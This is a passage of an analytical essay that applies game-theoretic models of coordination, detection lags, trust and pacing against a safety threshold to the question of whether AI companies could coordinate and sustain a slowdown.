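The main new effect of a shock that everybody sees is that it can make an attempt inevitable. In the baseline game, an attempt is never inevitable after a failure. A large enough fall in the critical mass pushes the floor below zero and brings back the dominance region.

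An inevitable attempt may still be tiny. In the running example, the first failure puts the floor at 0.217. Suppose that developers then get one more private signal, so that β is 2, and that the critical mass falls. Subtracting the fall from both the floor and the prior mean in equation (5) gives the following results:

| Fall in the critical mass | The race slows if the original θ is at most |
|---|---|
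| None | 0.22 (no second attempt) |
| 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |

After a lucky fall of 0.3 or 0.4, some developers are certain to slow, but so few that the race slows only where almost nobody needs to join. After a fall of 0.5, enough are certain to slow that the rest join them, and the race slows in every equilibrium for θ up to 0.81.

Now suppose that nobody sees the shocks. A failed attempt no longer proves that θ is above some floor, because the critical mass might have been unusually high that month. Some developers with very low signals may therefore be willing to slow at any date. If the shocks are small, almost every equilibrium of the baseline game has a close counterpart, including those in which hardly anyone tries again. If the size of the shocks is fixed and private signals become extremely precise, only one equilibrium remains at the next date. Between these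 two cases, more precise private signals can first create several equilibria and later remove them.

Multiple equilibria persist because everyone can still learn something about the present from a past failure. If governments, chip supplies and foreign competitors change a lot between attempts, an old failure should discourage developers less.

### Growing danger

Growing danger changes the payoffs instead of the critical mass. As the danger grows, b (the benefit of a successful slowdown) rises relative to k (the loss from a failed one), so c falls. Angeletos and colleagues mention that c could vary over time but do not work out this case.

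In the running example with β at 2, a second attempt becomes possible once c is about 0.23, which means b is about 3.4 times k. If b and k start equal and b doubles every year while k stays the same, reaching that ratio takes about 21 months. If k also grows by half each year, it takes more than four years.

But a rise in b never makes an attempt inevitable. However large b becomes, a small developer that expects to be alone after a failed attempt is still certain to lose k, so the race can continue even when all the developers recognise that the danger is enormous.

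Growing danger can force a slowdown only if slowing alone becomes worthwhile for at least one developer. A company might fear what its models could do inside its own offices, or expect to be held liable for them. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely describes such a case. A lab far enough ahead might also reduce the danger by itself, as the leader can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

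### A model in which the shocks settle the outcome

Repeated choice under changing conditions can produce a single equilibrium. *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) describes an economy in which people work either in manufacturing, which pays better the more people do it, or in cottage production. Manufacturing uses more energy, so it pays less when oil is expensive. Workers can switch sectors only at random times. Everyone sees the oil price and the size of each sector, so nobody has private information.

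If the oil price never changed, then over a range of prices workers could all end up in manufacturing or all in cottage production, depending on what people expected. Frankel and Pauzner let the price wander at random. Suppose that at $1,000 a barrel, cottage production is the better choice whatever anyone else does. A worker who gets a chance to switch at $999 knows that the price may well pass $1,000 before the next chance, and that others will then move into cottage production, so the worker chooses it too. Knowing this, workers also choose it at $998, and so on down. The same argument works upwards from a price so low that manufacturing is always better.

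The two arguments lead to the same conclusion. In the illustration, everyone who can switch chooses cottage production when the price is above $50 and manufacturing when it is below $10. Between these prices, the choice depends on how many people are already in each sector, not on expectations that could have been different. This holds however small the shocks are.

By inference, the danger from AI could play the part of the oil price, and training runs and contracts could be what stops developers from changing pace at will. Suppose that everyone knows θ is 0.75, and that a developer that has slowed gains at a rate b while enough others have slowed and loses at a rate k while they have not. Frankel and Pauzner's formula for small shocks then gives the value of b at which developers switch. (It assumes that payoffs change smoothly, so a sharp critical mass is an approximation.)

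Very patient developers slow once b exceeds 3k, the point at which b/(b + k) exceeds θ. The same condition holds in the one-shot global game with very precise signals. Now suppose that developers can change pace about once a year and discount the future at a rate of 0.5 a year. A slowdown is then harder to start than to keep going. If all developers are racing, they begin to slow only when b reaches 7k, but if all have already slowed, they stay slow until b drops below about 1.9k.

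Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001), in *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, study players who meet at random in pairs. As the time between chances to switch shrinks, everybody takes the risk-dominant action at the first opportunity, whatever the others are currently doing. Frankel and Burdzy, in *Shocks and Business Cycles*, find a unique equilibrium in a well-known model of booms and recessions, even when shocks tend to fade. So dynamic global games are only one way to add time to a coordination problem, and Guimaraes et al. (2020) warn that such games are hard to work with and may have several equilibria.

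The uniqueness result needs shocks with particular properties, and AI development has some of them. The danger is persistent, since a high level today makes a high level next month more likely. It is less clear that the danger changes often enough. If the shared estimate of it doesn't change for months between major reports, a developer just short of the switching point has no reason to expect others to cross it soon, and the reasoning behind the uniqueness result fails. Frankel and Pauzner's model allows occasional jumps, but only on top of constant small movements.

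Burdzy and colleagues also need the players who decide at any one moment to be a small part of the whole. Otherwise each player's best choice can depend on what the rest of that group does, and several equilibria can return. With four leading labs, each one is a quarter of the total, and a public report may prompt all four to reconsider in the same week. The argument also needs dominance regions, though these can be remote. Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge that players must also agree on fine details of how the shocks behave. Developers are far from such agreement, since they cannot yet agree on how much AI progress has sped up.

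### Whether the slowdown comes in time

None of these models links when players act to when acting stops being useful. The bubble model comes closest, because it has an outside deadline. With the 40-month window, every trader knows roughly when the deadline falls, yet the bubble lasts until then.

A slowdown that is certain to come eventually may still come too late. Suppose that each quarter brings a 10 percent chance of a shock severe enough to make a successful slowdown inevitable. If no such shock comes, there is a 10 percent chance that the quarter ends with the race past the point of no return. A severe shock is certain to arrive eventually, but it arrives before the point of no return only 53 percent of the time. The jump in capabilities that frightens everyone into slowing down could also be the one that makes slowing down useless. If that is true of half the severe shocks, the chance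 of a timely slowdown drops to 26 percent.

Growing danger can produce a slowdown in time only if it raises the benefit of slowing faster than the acceleration raises the disadvantage of falling behind. At least one developer, or a group small enough to trust one another, also has to act without waiting for the rest, and the others have to notice soon enough to follow. All of this has to happen early, because developers need time to change course even after deciding to.

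That last delay can be long. In the example where developers can change pace about once a year, it takes about 17 months from when the first ones begin slowing until three quarters have slowed. If they could change pace every three months on average, they would begin when b reached about 3.8k instead of 7k, and three quarters would have slowed within about four months. Shorter commitments to training runs and chip purchases would therefore help a slowdown start earlier and spread faster, but they would also make it easier to speed up again.

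## Who stops first when a rival's stop is seen late

A slowdown can spread only if companies notice that a rival has slowed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how quickly companies must notice for any of them to be willing to stop first.

Two firms each advance a technology at a fixed speed, so a firm's technology level is the time it has spent in the race. A firm that stops can't restart, which the paper justifies by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard of disaster lasts until both have stopped, after which both keep earning from what they have built. A firm that stops alone falls behind but remains as exposed to disaster as before.

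### If each firm sees the other stop at once

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm immediately sees when its rival stops. The technology then ends up between two levels. The lower is where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. It stops once the proportional growth in its profit from a small advance has fallen to the hazard rate. The upper level, or ceiling, is where a firm tied with its rival would stop by the same comparison if it assumed the rival would stay where it is. Such a firm is too optimistic about its prospects, so the danger must be high before it wants to stop.

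In one of the paper's illustrations, the firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm's prize grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of its own technology. When the firms are level, a small lead also raises its share at a rate of 0.5, so its profit grows at 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows continuously at 40 percent per unit. It reaches 0.8 at a technology level of about 3.5, which is the ceiling. A monopolist would stop at about 1.9. With these numbers, competition takes both firms to the ceiling, over 80 percent further than a monopolist would go.

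The race goes no further than the ceiling because of backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling and one stops. The other's best reply is to stop too, since going on isn't worth the hazard even against a rival that stands still. A firm at the ceiling therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will follow at once. If it races on instead, the best it can hope for is what it would get against a rival that stood still, and beyond the ceiling that is worse than stopping, so it stops. The argument also works with more than two firms, because each stop leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

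The repeated global game always had an equilibrium in which nobody tried to slow down again. In this game, no equilibrium has the firms racing forever if the ceiling is finite. Each firm makes up half of the race, its rival sees what it does, and both know how dangerous the race is.

### How fast the news must travel

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random detection lag with mean 1/ω, where ω is the rate at which news arrives. The firm then knows that its rival has stopped, but not when. Until the news arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

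Fudenberg and Koh use a simple case to find out how long a lag the firms can tolerate. A firm at level x with a rival at level y earns a profit of e^(αx − βy), so α measures how much it gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate r. The hazard λ is constant and greater than α, so from the start the firms are at the ceiling and each wants to stop if the other does.

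If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, while discounting and the risk of disaster reduce their expected value at r + λ. As a multiple of current profit, racing is worth

V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β)

A firm that stops first sees its profit shrink at rate β, with the hazard still in force. At rate ω, the rival gets the news and stops, which leaves the firm with a safe income worth 1/r times its profit at that moment. Stopping first is therefore worth

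V_S = (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω)

This is more than V_R when (r + ω)(r + λ − α + β) is greater than r(r + λ + β + ω). Most of the terms cancel, leaving

ω > rα/(λ − α + β)

Below this cutoff, racing forever is an equilibrium, although the firms could also stop together. Above it, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium.

The paper's example sets r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives a cutoff of 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. These numbers don't meet the paper's stated condition r > α − β, but the values stay finite without it. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times current profit, and a joint stop is worth 10 times. The table compares stopping first with stopping second. A firm that stops second keeps racing until it learns that its rival has stopped.

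| Mean detection lag, 1/ω | Value of going first | Value of going second | Advantage of going second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.75 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 2.19 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 | 0.07 |

A mean lag of 15 is very long in this example, because the average time to disaster is 1. At the cutoff, the chance that the rival gets the news before disaster strikes is one in sixteen. Stopping first is still as good as racing, because a safe future is worth much more than a race that will probably end soon.

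If one unit of time is five years, the hazard is 20 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent a year, and firms could tolerate a mean lag of 75 years. Companies may be less patient, but even at a discount rate of 15 percent a year the limit is 10 years. By these figures, a lag of a few months would not by itself keep AI companies racing if they knew the hazard and trusted each other to respond. The lag matters more when the hazard only just exceeds α and a rival's progress does little harm. Firms could tolerate a mean lag of only about eight months if α were 10 percent a year, β were 1 percent a year, the discount rate were 15 percent a year, and the hazard were barely above α.

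The formula also shows that a larger β makes the first stop easier. A firm that stops suffers from its rival's progress only until the rival learns of the stop, whereas a firm in a race suffers from it for as long as the race lasts.

### A war of attrition

Even when stopping first is better than racing forever, each firm would rather stop second. Economists call this a war of attrition. Until the firm still racing detects its rival's stop, it gains from its own progress, and the firm that has stopped loses from that progress. When detection is quick, the advantage of stopping second is about (α + β)/(rω).

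This advantage shrinks in proportion to the lag, but while both firms race on, each loses value at a rate of about (λ − α + β)/r, however short the lag is. With fast detection, the advantage is too small to justify holding out for long, so the firms soon stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot, the distance the technology travels beyond the ceiling, is at most of order 1/ω, so halving the mean lag roughly halves the bound.

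The proof's reasoning also bounds the overshoot in the example. A firm that stops now gets at least V_S, which with fast detection is only about (λ + β)/(rω) less than the value of a joint stop. A firm therefore keeps racing only if it expects to lose no more than this from the delay. Dividing by the loss per unit of time gives an expected wait before the first stop of at most (λ + β)/(λ − α + β) mean lags, or about 1.7. The second firm then takes up to one more lag, on average, to learn of the stop.

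If the mean lag is three months, the firms therefore overshoot by at most about eight months on average. With a hazard of 20 percent a year, the chance of disaster during that time can still be about 12 percent. If AI doubled the speed of development, the technology would also advance twice as far in those eight months.

This result requires conditions on payoffs far along in the race, in particular that a rival's progress continues to hurt a firm. It also assumes that a firm will stop once it knows its rival has.

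### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a type of firm that never stops, whatever its rival does. They call it "crazy", a label that refers only to its behavior. Each firm is rational with probability p, and its rival knows only the odds, ℓ = p/(1 − p). The paper's first version, from July 2026, called these odds "trust" and the speed of detection "transparency".

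Trust matters in different ways for the two routes to a stop. A firm that goes first gambles that its rival is rational. If it is, the rival will stop when the news arrives, and the firm gains V_S − V_R compared with racing. If it isn't, the firm has fallen behind a rival that will never stop. Its position is then worth 1/(r + λ + β), or 0.74 in the example, so it loses 0.44 compared with racing. Going first is worthwhile if the odds are at least

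0.44/(V_S − V_R)

The other route is for both to stop at an agreed moment. Here the temptation is to break the agreement, race on, and stop only after news that the rival kept its word. Against a crazy rival this saves the same 0.44. Against a rational rival it costs the difference between a joint stop, worth 10, and going second. Writing V_W for the value of going second, a firm keeps the agreement if the odds are at least

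0.44/(10 − V_W)

Faster detection makes going first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to wait for confirmation, so an agreement to stop together needs more trust. (If ω is below β, the most tempting way to break the agreement is to stop slightly late, and the odds required stay fixed at about 0.07.)

When stopping together takes less trust than going first, there are three zones:

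- **Low trust:** every equilibrium has both firms racing forever, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust:** rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- **High trust:** racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the probability of this is at most the square of the odds needed to go first divided by the actual odds.

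When going first takes less trust than stopping together, the medium zone disappears.

Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, a probability of about 8 percent. The table shows the effect of faster detection.

| Detection rate ω | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to go first | Result at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.35 | A joint stop and an endless race are both possible |
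| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | An endless race is certain |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.06 | An endless race is no longer certain |

The joint stop breaks down when the detection rate ω reaches about 0.43, because each firm would then rather check whether its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Going first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.79. Between these rates, the race continues because better monitoring has ended the joint stop but has not yet made it worthwhile to go first. Above 1.79, stopping the race requires one firm to lead and the other to follow, and the guarantee that this will happen is weak. At a rate of 5, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 50 percent, and even instant detection lowers this limit only to 30 percent.

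In this example, a little more trust would help more than faster detection. If each firm saw at least a 12 percent chance that its rival was trustworthy, disaster would not be certain at any rate of detection. But that threshold is low because the race is so deadly. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 42 percent, because a firm would have more to lose by giving up a race that may last a while.

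In the calendar version, with a unit of five years, the dangerous range covers mean lags of about three to twelve years, much longer than AI companies would take to notice that a rival had stopped training models. At a lag of three months, stopping first requires only 5 percent confidence in the rival, while stopping together requires 64 percent. If these numbers were roughly right, AI companies should worry less about fixing a common date and more about finding someone to go first.

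### What more transparency would do

In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summed up the lesson as "trust, but verify". He argued that a slowdown would need ways for companies to share information about their AI development and tools for checking it, and saw parallels with nuclear arms control. The paper supports verification, but Clark also reported its qualification that somewhat better monitoring can be worse than none for firms with little trust in each other.

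A proposal from July 2026 would have made detection much faster. Axios' *First look* (2026) described an essay calling for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Such openness would raise ω and might also raise trust, because a rival could watch a company prepare to stop instead of guessing whether it would. Detection and trust are separate quantities in the model, so the gain in trust is an inference.

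Openness would reveal how advanced each company is as well as whether it has stopped. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier modeling paper, finds that knowing how advanced rivals are can reduce or increase the danger. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety to win if they discover that they are close. A company could avoid some of this risk by publishing whether it is still training larger models, but not how good they are.

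### Waiting for a rival and waiting for the facts

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know from the start how dangerous the technology is. Each waits because it hopes the other will stop first, or because it wants proof that the other has stopped. Arguments for waiting until the evidence improves therefore do not justify this kind of delay, since even conclusive evidence of the danger would leave the firms with the same reason to wait.

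From outside, the two kinds of waiting can look the same, and a company waiting for its rivals may prefer to say that the science is unsettled. The stated reason is therefore less revealing than what would end the delay. Anthropic's position by the summer of 2026, that it would slow or pause if rivals near the frontier verifiably did so, was a case of waiting for rivals. Proof that a competitor had slowed would matter more to such a company than another assessment of how fast AI was accelerating, whereas a company that really doubted the danger would carry on despite that proof.

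### Limits of the model

Firms in the model cannot restart, so a firm that stops gives up more, and sends rivals a more convincing signal, than any AI company had by the end of 2026. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was a pause, so a rival that noticed it could not conclude that Anthropic had left the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms adjust their pace and resume after a pause.

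The model also has only two firms. The backward-induction argument extends to more, but the paper works out the effects of slow news and low trust only for two. With four labs, the first to stop might have to wait for three others to get the news and respond, and a single lab that never stopped would keep the hazard going for everyone.

Another assumption is that the danger ends when development does. An appendix considers a hazard that persists after development stops, at the level set by the most advanced technology. Stopping then prevents only the additional danger that further progress would bring. If the hazard were constant, as in the main example, further progress would add no danger, so no firm would have a reason to stop. This version may fit the risk that people misuse models already released, while the main version fits the risk of losing control of the next model.

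A disaster costs the firms only their own future profits. A company that also cared about harm to everyone else would be willing to stop earlier.

### If firms learn the hazard in stages

The paper does not cover firms that learn about the danger at different times, so what follows is inference. Suppose one firm already knows the hazard is 1, and its rival will take one more unit of time, on average, to learn this. Each firm immediately sees when the other stops and is willing to stop as soon as both know the hazard.

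With the paper's other numbers, the convinced firm's position is worth about 5.9 times current profit if it races until its rival is convinced too, but only 4.7 times if it stops now. Stopping now would lose it ground without making it any safer, because the hazard remains while its rival keeps advancing. So it keeps racing, although it knows the danger, expects its rival to become convinced, and would face no detection lag. The last firm to be convinced then determines when the race ends.

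Stopping first can be worthwhile if it helps persuade the rival. A firm that gives up a profitable race has probably seen something alarming, and its rival may take the stop as evidence. In this example, stopping first is worthwhile if it shortens the time the rival still needs to be convinced by a little over 40 percent. Publishing the alarming evidence might achieve the same with less sacrifice, though rivals may find it less convincing than a decision to give up profits.

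Staged learning could also affect trust. While the evidence is weak, a rival that keeps racing may not be convinced yet. Once strong evidence is public, that explanation becomes less plausible, and the rival looks more like a firm that will never stop. The same evidence could therefore make each company want a joint stop more but be less confident that the other would take part. In the example with odds of 0.09 and a detection rate of 0.3, the joint stop would become impossible if trust fell only slightly, to below 0.08.

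## Slowing the pace and keeping a slowdown in place

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. The AI companies that called for a slowdown in 2026 mostly meant a milder one, in which they would keep developing, but no faster than safety work advanced, and could speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves this way without a government making them.

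### A race against a safety threshold

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard of a disaster depends only on the more capable firm. It is zero while that firm's capability is at or below the threshold and positive once it is above, where it stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

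A system already above the threshold therefore stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, whereas a joint stop in the earlier model removed the danger at once.

As before, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β is the rate at which its rival's progress reduces it, and r is the discount rate. Suppose that the firms are tied exactly at the threshold. If both pace, which means moving at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and disaster never comes. As a multiple of current profit, pacing is worth

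V_P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard rises as they pull away from safety. Fudenberg and Koh sum up that rising hazard in one number, the effective hazard h, which is the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same:

V_R = 1/(r − (α − β) + h)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β). A higher boundary applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. By pacing for a while, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard, which is a good trade if h is above (1 − g)α. Together the two boundaries give the paper's main result:

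| Effective hazard h | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing, depending on expectations |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

In these equilibria, firms respond only to the current positions of both firms and of safety. At intermediate hazards, both firms would rather pace together than race together. But with a constant hazard, a firm whose rival never reacted would do better by racing, whether the rival raced or paced. Without reactions, then, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a coordination problem because each firm sees the other's speed and can match it at once, so a firm that speeds up gets a joint race instead of a lead.

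Faster safety research favours pacing because it leaves less extra growth for a racing firm to gain. It can also make a race less dangerous, since safety falls behind more slowly, but the loss of extra growth matters more in the paper's model. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to 0.75 halves both, so a constant hazard of 0.4, which allowed only racing before, now allows pacing too. More patient firms are also more willing to pace, as long as the hazard grows with distance. But faster safety research alone cannot guarantee pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, a race can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

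The most profitable arrangement is not always the safest. For some intermediate hazards, when the sum of a firm's discount rate and the hazard is less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing steadily. Each firm waits for its turn because it expects the other to do the same later. Taking turns exposes them to a risk of disaster that steady pacing would avoid.

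### What a trial slowdown costs

The paper works through a case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, so racing and pacing are both possible. The leader starts at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. The leader considers pacing until the follower catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. During that time, the leader's progress raises its profit at a rate of 1 and the follower's progress lowers it at the same rate, so the leader's profit stays flat.

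If the follower keeps racing after catching up and the leader then resumes racing, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 times for racing from the start. The leader won't try the slowdown in this case because it leaves the leader about 1.5 percent worse off.

If the follower paces once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370. A leader unsure of its rival should therefore try slowing down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will join in. The paper doesn't include this kind of uncertainty, so the threshold is an inference. It is low because the leader loses only a small lead and can race again if the rival doesn't join in. A firm with a larger lead would have to wait longer for its rival to catch up and would lose more.

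The follower should race while it is behind, even if both firms want to end up pacing. Slowing early would keep the gap open and make waiting less attractive to the leader. So a follower that races while the leader slows down may still accept the slowdown, and only what it does after catching up can show otherwise.

A leader that refuses to slow immediately may still slow later. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard is just high enough to rule out an endless race, but a leader already above the threshold still prefers to race a little further before it pauses.

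### When it is too late to wait

Suppose the firms are tied but already above the threshold. Before they can pace, they have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they earn no extra profit from progress while the hazard continues. Beyond a certain distance above the threshold, racing is worth more to both firms than waiting, and even the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing then has the firms race.

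In the worked case, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above safety, and solving the paper's equations gives a cutoff distance of about 0.65. Firms at the cutoff would have to pause for about 1.3 units of time and would have roughly a 7 percent chance of surviving the pause, so they would rather take whatever profits they can before the disaster.

"Too late" here means too late for a pause to serve the firms' interests. Racing from that point is certain to end in disaster, while pausing still gives a 7 percent chance of permanent safety. A government that cared about the public would still choose to pause long after the firms had lost any reason to.

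Firms that start at the threshold and race would have only about a 7 percent chance of reaching 0.65 without a disaster. The cutoff therefore matters most to firms already well ahead of safety when they recognise the danger.

### Racing in secret

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability at every moment. AI companies use their best models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L. A model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only L units of time after its firm builds it. A firm can now promise to pace, race for time L, and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can race in response, but the cheating firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

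With a constant hazard λ, the value of cheating in this way is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−mL))/m + e^(−mL)/(m + β(1 − g)), where m = r − α + βg + λ

The first term is the profit earned while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit from the race that follows. Cheating becomes more valuable as the lag grows. The longest lag that still permits pacing, L*, is the one at which B(L*) equals the value of pacing. With the same α, β, r and g as before, the value of pacing is 0.4, and L* depends on the hazard as follows:

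| Constant hazard λ | Longest lag L* that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |

Below a hazard of 0.5, no lag is short enough. From 1 upwards, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because the danger alone is enough to keep each of them from racing ahead. But with any lag, however short, a joint race is also an equilibrium, even at high hazards. (The paper uses a weaker test of equilibrium in this part, which doesn't require every threat to be credible.)

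The length of these lags in calendar time depends on how quickly racing raises profit. If a firm racing at full speed raised its profit at a rate of 10 percent a year, one unit of time would be 20 years, and firms facing a hazard of 0.6 could tolerate a lag of 21 months. If the rate were 200 percent a year, one unit would be one year, and the same firms could tolerate a lag of about a month. The second case implies an absurdly high discount rate, so neither case is a forecast, but the comparison suggests that secrecy is more damaging in a fast-growing business. Outsiders waited sixteen weeks for METR's assessment of Anthropic's July models. If one unit were one year, a lag that long would rule out pacing unless the hazard were at least 0.78.

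Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an evaluator like METR that works inside the company. In *Racing to Ruin*, somewhat faster detection could break a joint stop because each firm preferred to check on the other first. Faster detection doesn't have this drawback in this paper's model, where neither firm doubts that its rival is rational.

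### Leaving for fear that the other will leave

Both firms in this model know the hazard and the safety threshold exactly. Real companies would keep receiving private evidence during a slowdown, which might lead any of them to wonder whether the others were about to leave.

Chassang's (2010) *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* studies this kind of worry. Two players decide in each period whether to stay in a partnership or leave it, and the partnership ends for good as soon as either leaves. The value of staying, w, is drawn again each period, and each player observes it with a small private error. In a slowdown, leaving would mean going back to racing permanently.

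An earlier version, in Chassang (2007), *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, includes a numerical example. Next period counts for 0.7 times as much as this one, and V is the value of a partnership that is still going:

| | The other stays | The other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | w + 0.7V | w + 0.5 |
| Leave | 6 | 5 |

The mean of w is 3 and its standard deviation is 1. If both players saw w exactly, their best equilibrium would be to stay whenever w + 0.7V was at least 6. V would then be about 9.9, so they would stay unless w fell below about −0.9, which happens less than once in 10,000 periods. The loss a player suffers if the other leaves first would not matter, because neither would ever stay while the other left.

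With even a tiny private error, a player near the cutoff can't tell whether the other has seen a slightly better or a slightly worse signal. It therefore stays only if staying is better when the other is equally likely to stay or leave. This raises the cutoff for w from −0.9 to about 2.7. The partnership now has about a 37 percent chance of breaking down in each period and survives fewer than two periods on average. V falls to 7.4. The partnership breaks down more often because the players fear making different choices, even though they almost never do. With precise signals, when one leaves, the other nearly always does too.

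In the one-shot global game, private noise leaves a single equilibrium. In the dynamic game, it narrows the range of equilibria but may leave several. There is only one with a standard deviation of 1, but there are three with 0.2. In the best equilibrium, worth about 9.5, the players practically never leave, while in the worst, worth about 5.2, they leave almost immediately. The middle one is unstable, so a little optimism or pessimism moves the players to one of the others. This suggests that if conditions change little from month to month, a slowdown might last for years or collapse in its first month, depending on what the companies expect of one another.

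Chassang shows that when a partnership's value hardly changes, cooperation survives the fear of miscoordination if the value of continuing it exceeds the sum of the gain from leaving while the other stays and the loss from staying while the other leaves. With w fixed at 3 in the example, a player that stays while the other leaves loses 3 in that period, and cooperation would survive a loss of up to 5.5. If the loss were larger, immediate exit would be the only robust outcome, although with perfect information cooperation would be possible no matter how large the loss.

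For AI developers, the rule implies that a slowdown is more likely to last if a company loses little when another defects and pulls ahead. Detecting defection quickly would help, as would being able to return quickly to full speed. Another of Chassang's examples suggests that, when the loss from a partner's defection is large enough, richer partners cooperate more easily because they can better bear it, under plausible assumptions about people's attitude to risk. A lab that depends on its next funding round may therefore be less willing to cooperate than one inside a large, profitable company, even if both see the same evidence of danger.

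The comparison's one serious weakness is that Chassang's players learn w after every period and then face a new one, so their evidence never builds up, whereas the danger from AI acceleration probably persists and evidence about it accumulates.

### Learning separately and acting together

Basu and colleagues study a game with an unknown fact that never changes, in which two players alternate between joint investment and cooling-off periods. If we apply the game to a slowdown, the unknown fact is whether the danger is real, and investing means slowing for one period. If the danger is real and both players slow, each gains 1 − c. Otherwise, a player that slows loses c.

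To slow in a single period, a player must be confident enough that the danger is real and that, if so, its rival would slow too. It slows if the product of these two probabilities is at least c. When c is 0.5, a player that puts both at 70 percent does not slow, because 0.7 times 0.7 is 0.49.

Over many periods the players can meet both requirements. Their private evidence accumulates, and if the danger is real, they come to know it and to know that the other knows. Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008) named this process in *Common Learning*. Two players have commonly learned a fact when each is nearly certain of it, each is nearly certain that the other is nearly certain, and so on without end. The paper shows that private learning always leads to common learning when each player's signals take finitely many values and follow the same pattern over time, even if the two players' signals are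 related. The proof uses the idea that a player whose evidence looks typical for a given fact expects the other player's evidence to look even more typical.

Common learning can fail when there are infinitely many possible signals, as Cripps and colleagues show by example. *Common Identification and Common Learning* (Cripps, 2024) describes what people still commonly learn when the 2008 conditions don't hold. AI companies don't clearly meet those conditions. They change their models and tests every few months, so this year's evidence doesn't follow last year's pattern. This suggests that a fixed set of shared tests with a limited number of possible results would help each lab judge what the others had concluded.

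Even common learning doesn't guarantee that players will act. In the model of Basu and colleagues, the players commonly learn the truth whatever strategies they follow, but in one equilibrium they never invest. To invest, they also need a shared expectation that they will act on what they know.

In the equilibrium where the players do act, the cooling-off period enforces cooperation. A player that doesn't slow when it is time to triggers a long wait before the next opportunity, so it gains little by holding back to see what its rival does. It therefore slows as soon as its belief in the danger is a little above c. Each wait must be long enough to restore the confidence of even a player that has seen only discouraging evidence. That player's belief could be lower after a breakdown in the tenth year than after one in the first, so the rule may need longer waits later.

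The proof also shows that a slowdown is more likely to last if the players are more confident when it begins. Let c be 0.5, and suppose the danger is real. If both players are at least 95 percent sure of the danger when they begin, the chance that they continue forever is at least 78 percent, and if both are at least 99 percent sure, it is at least 96 percent. Starting from even odds, reaching 99 percent takes about 1.6 times as many signals on average as reaching 95 percent. A slowdown that starts later is therefore less likely to break down. However, in this model nothing gets worse while the players wait.

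### If one side can win for good

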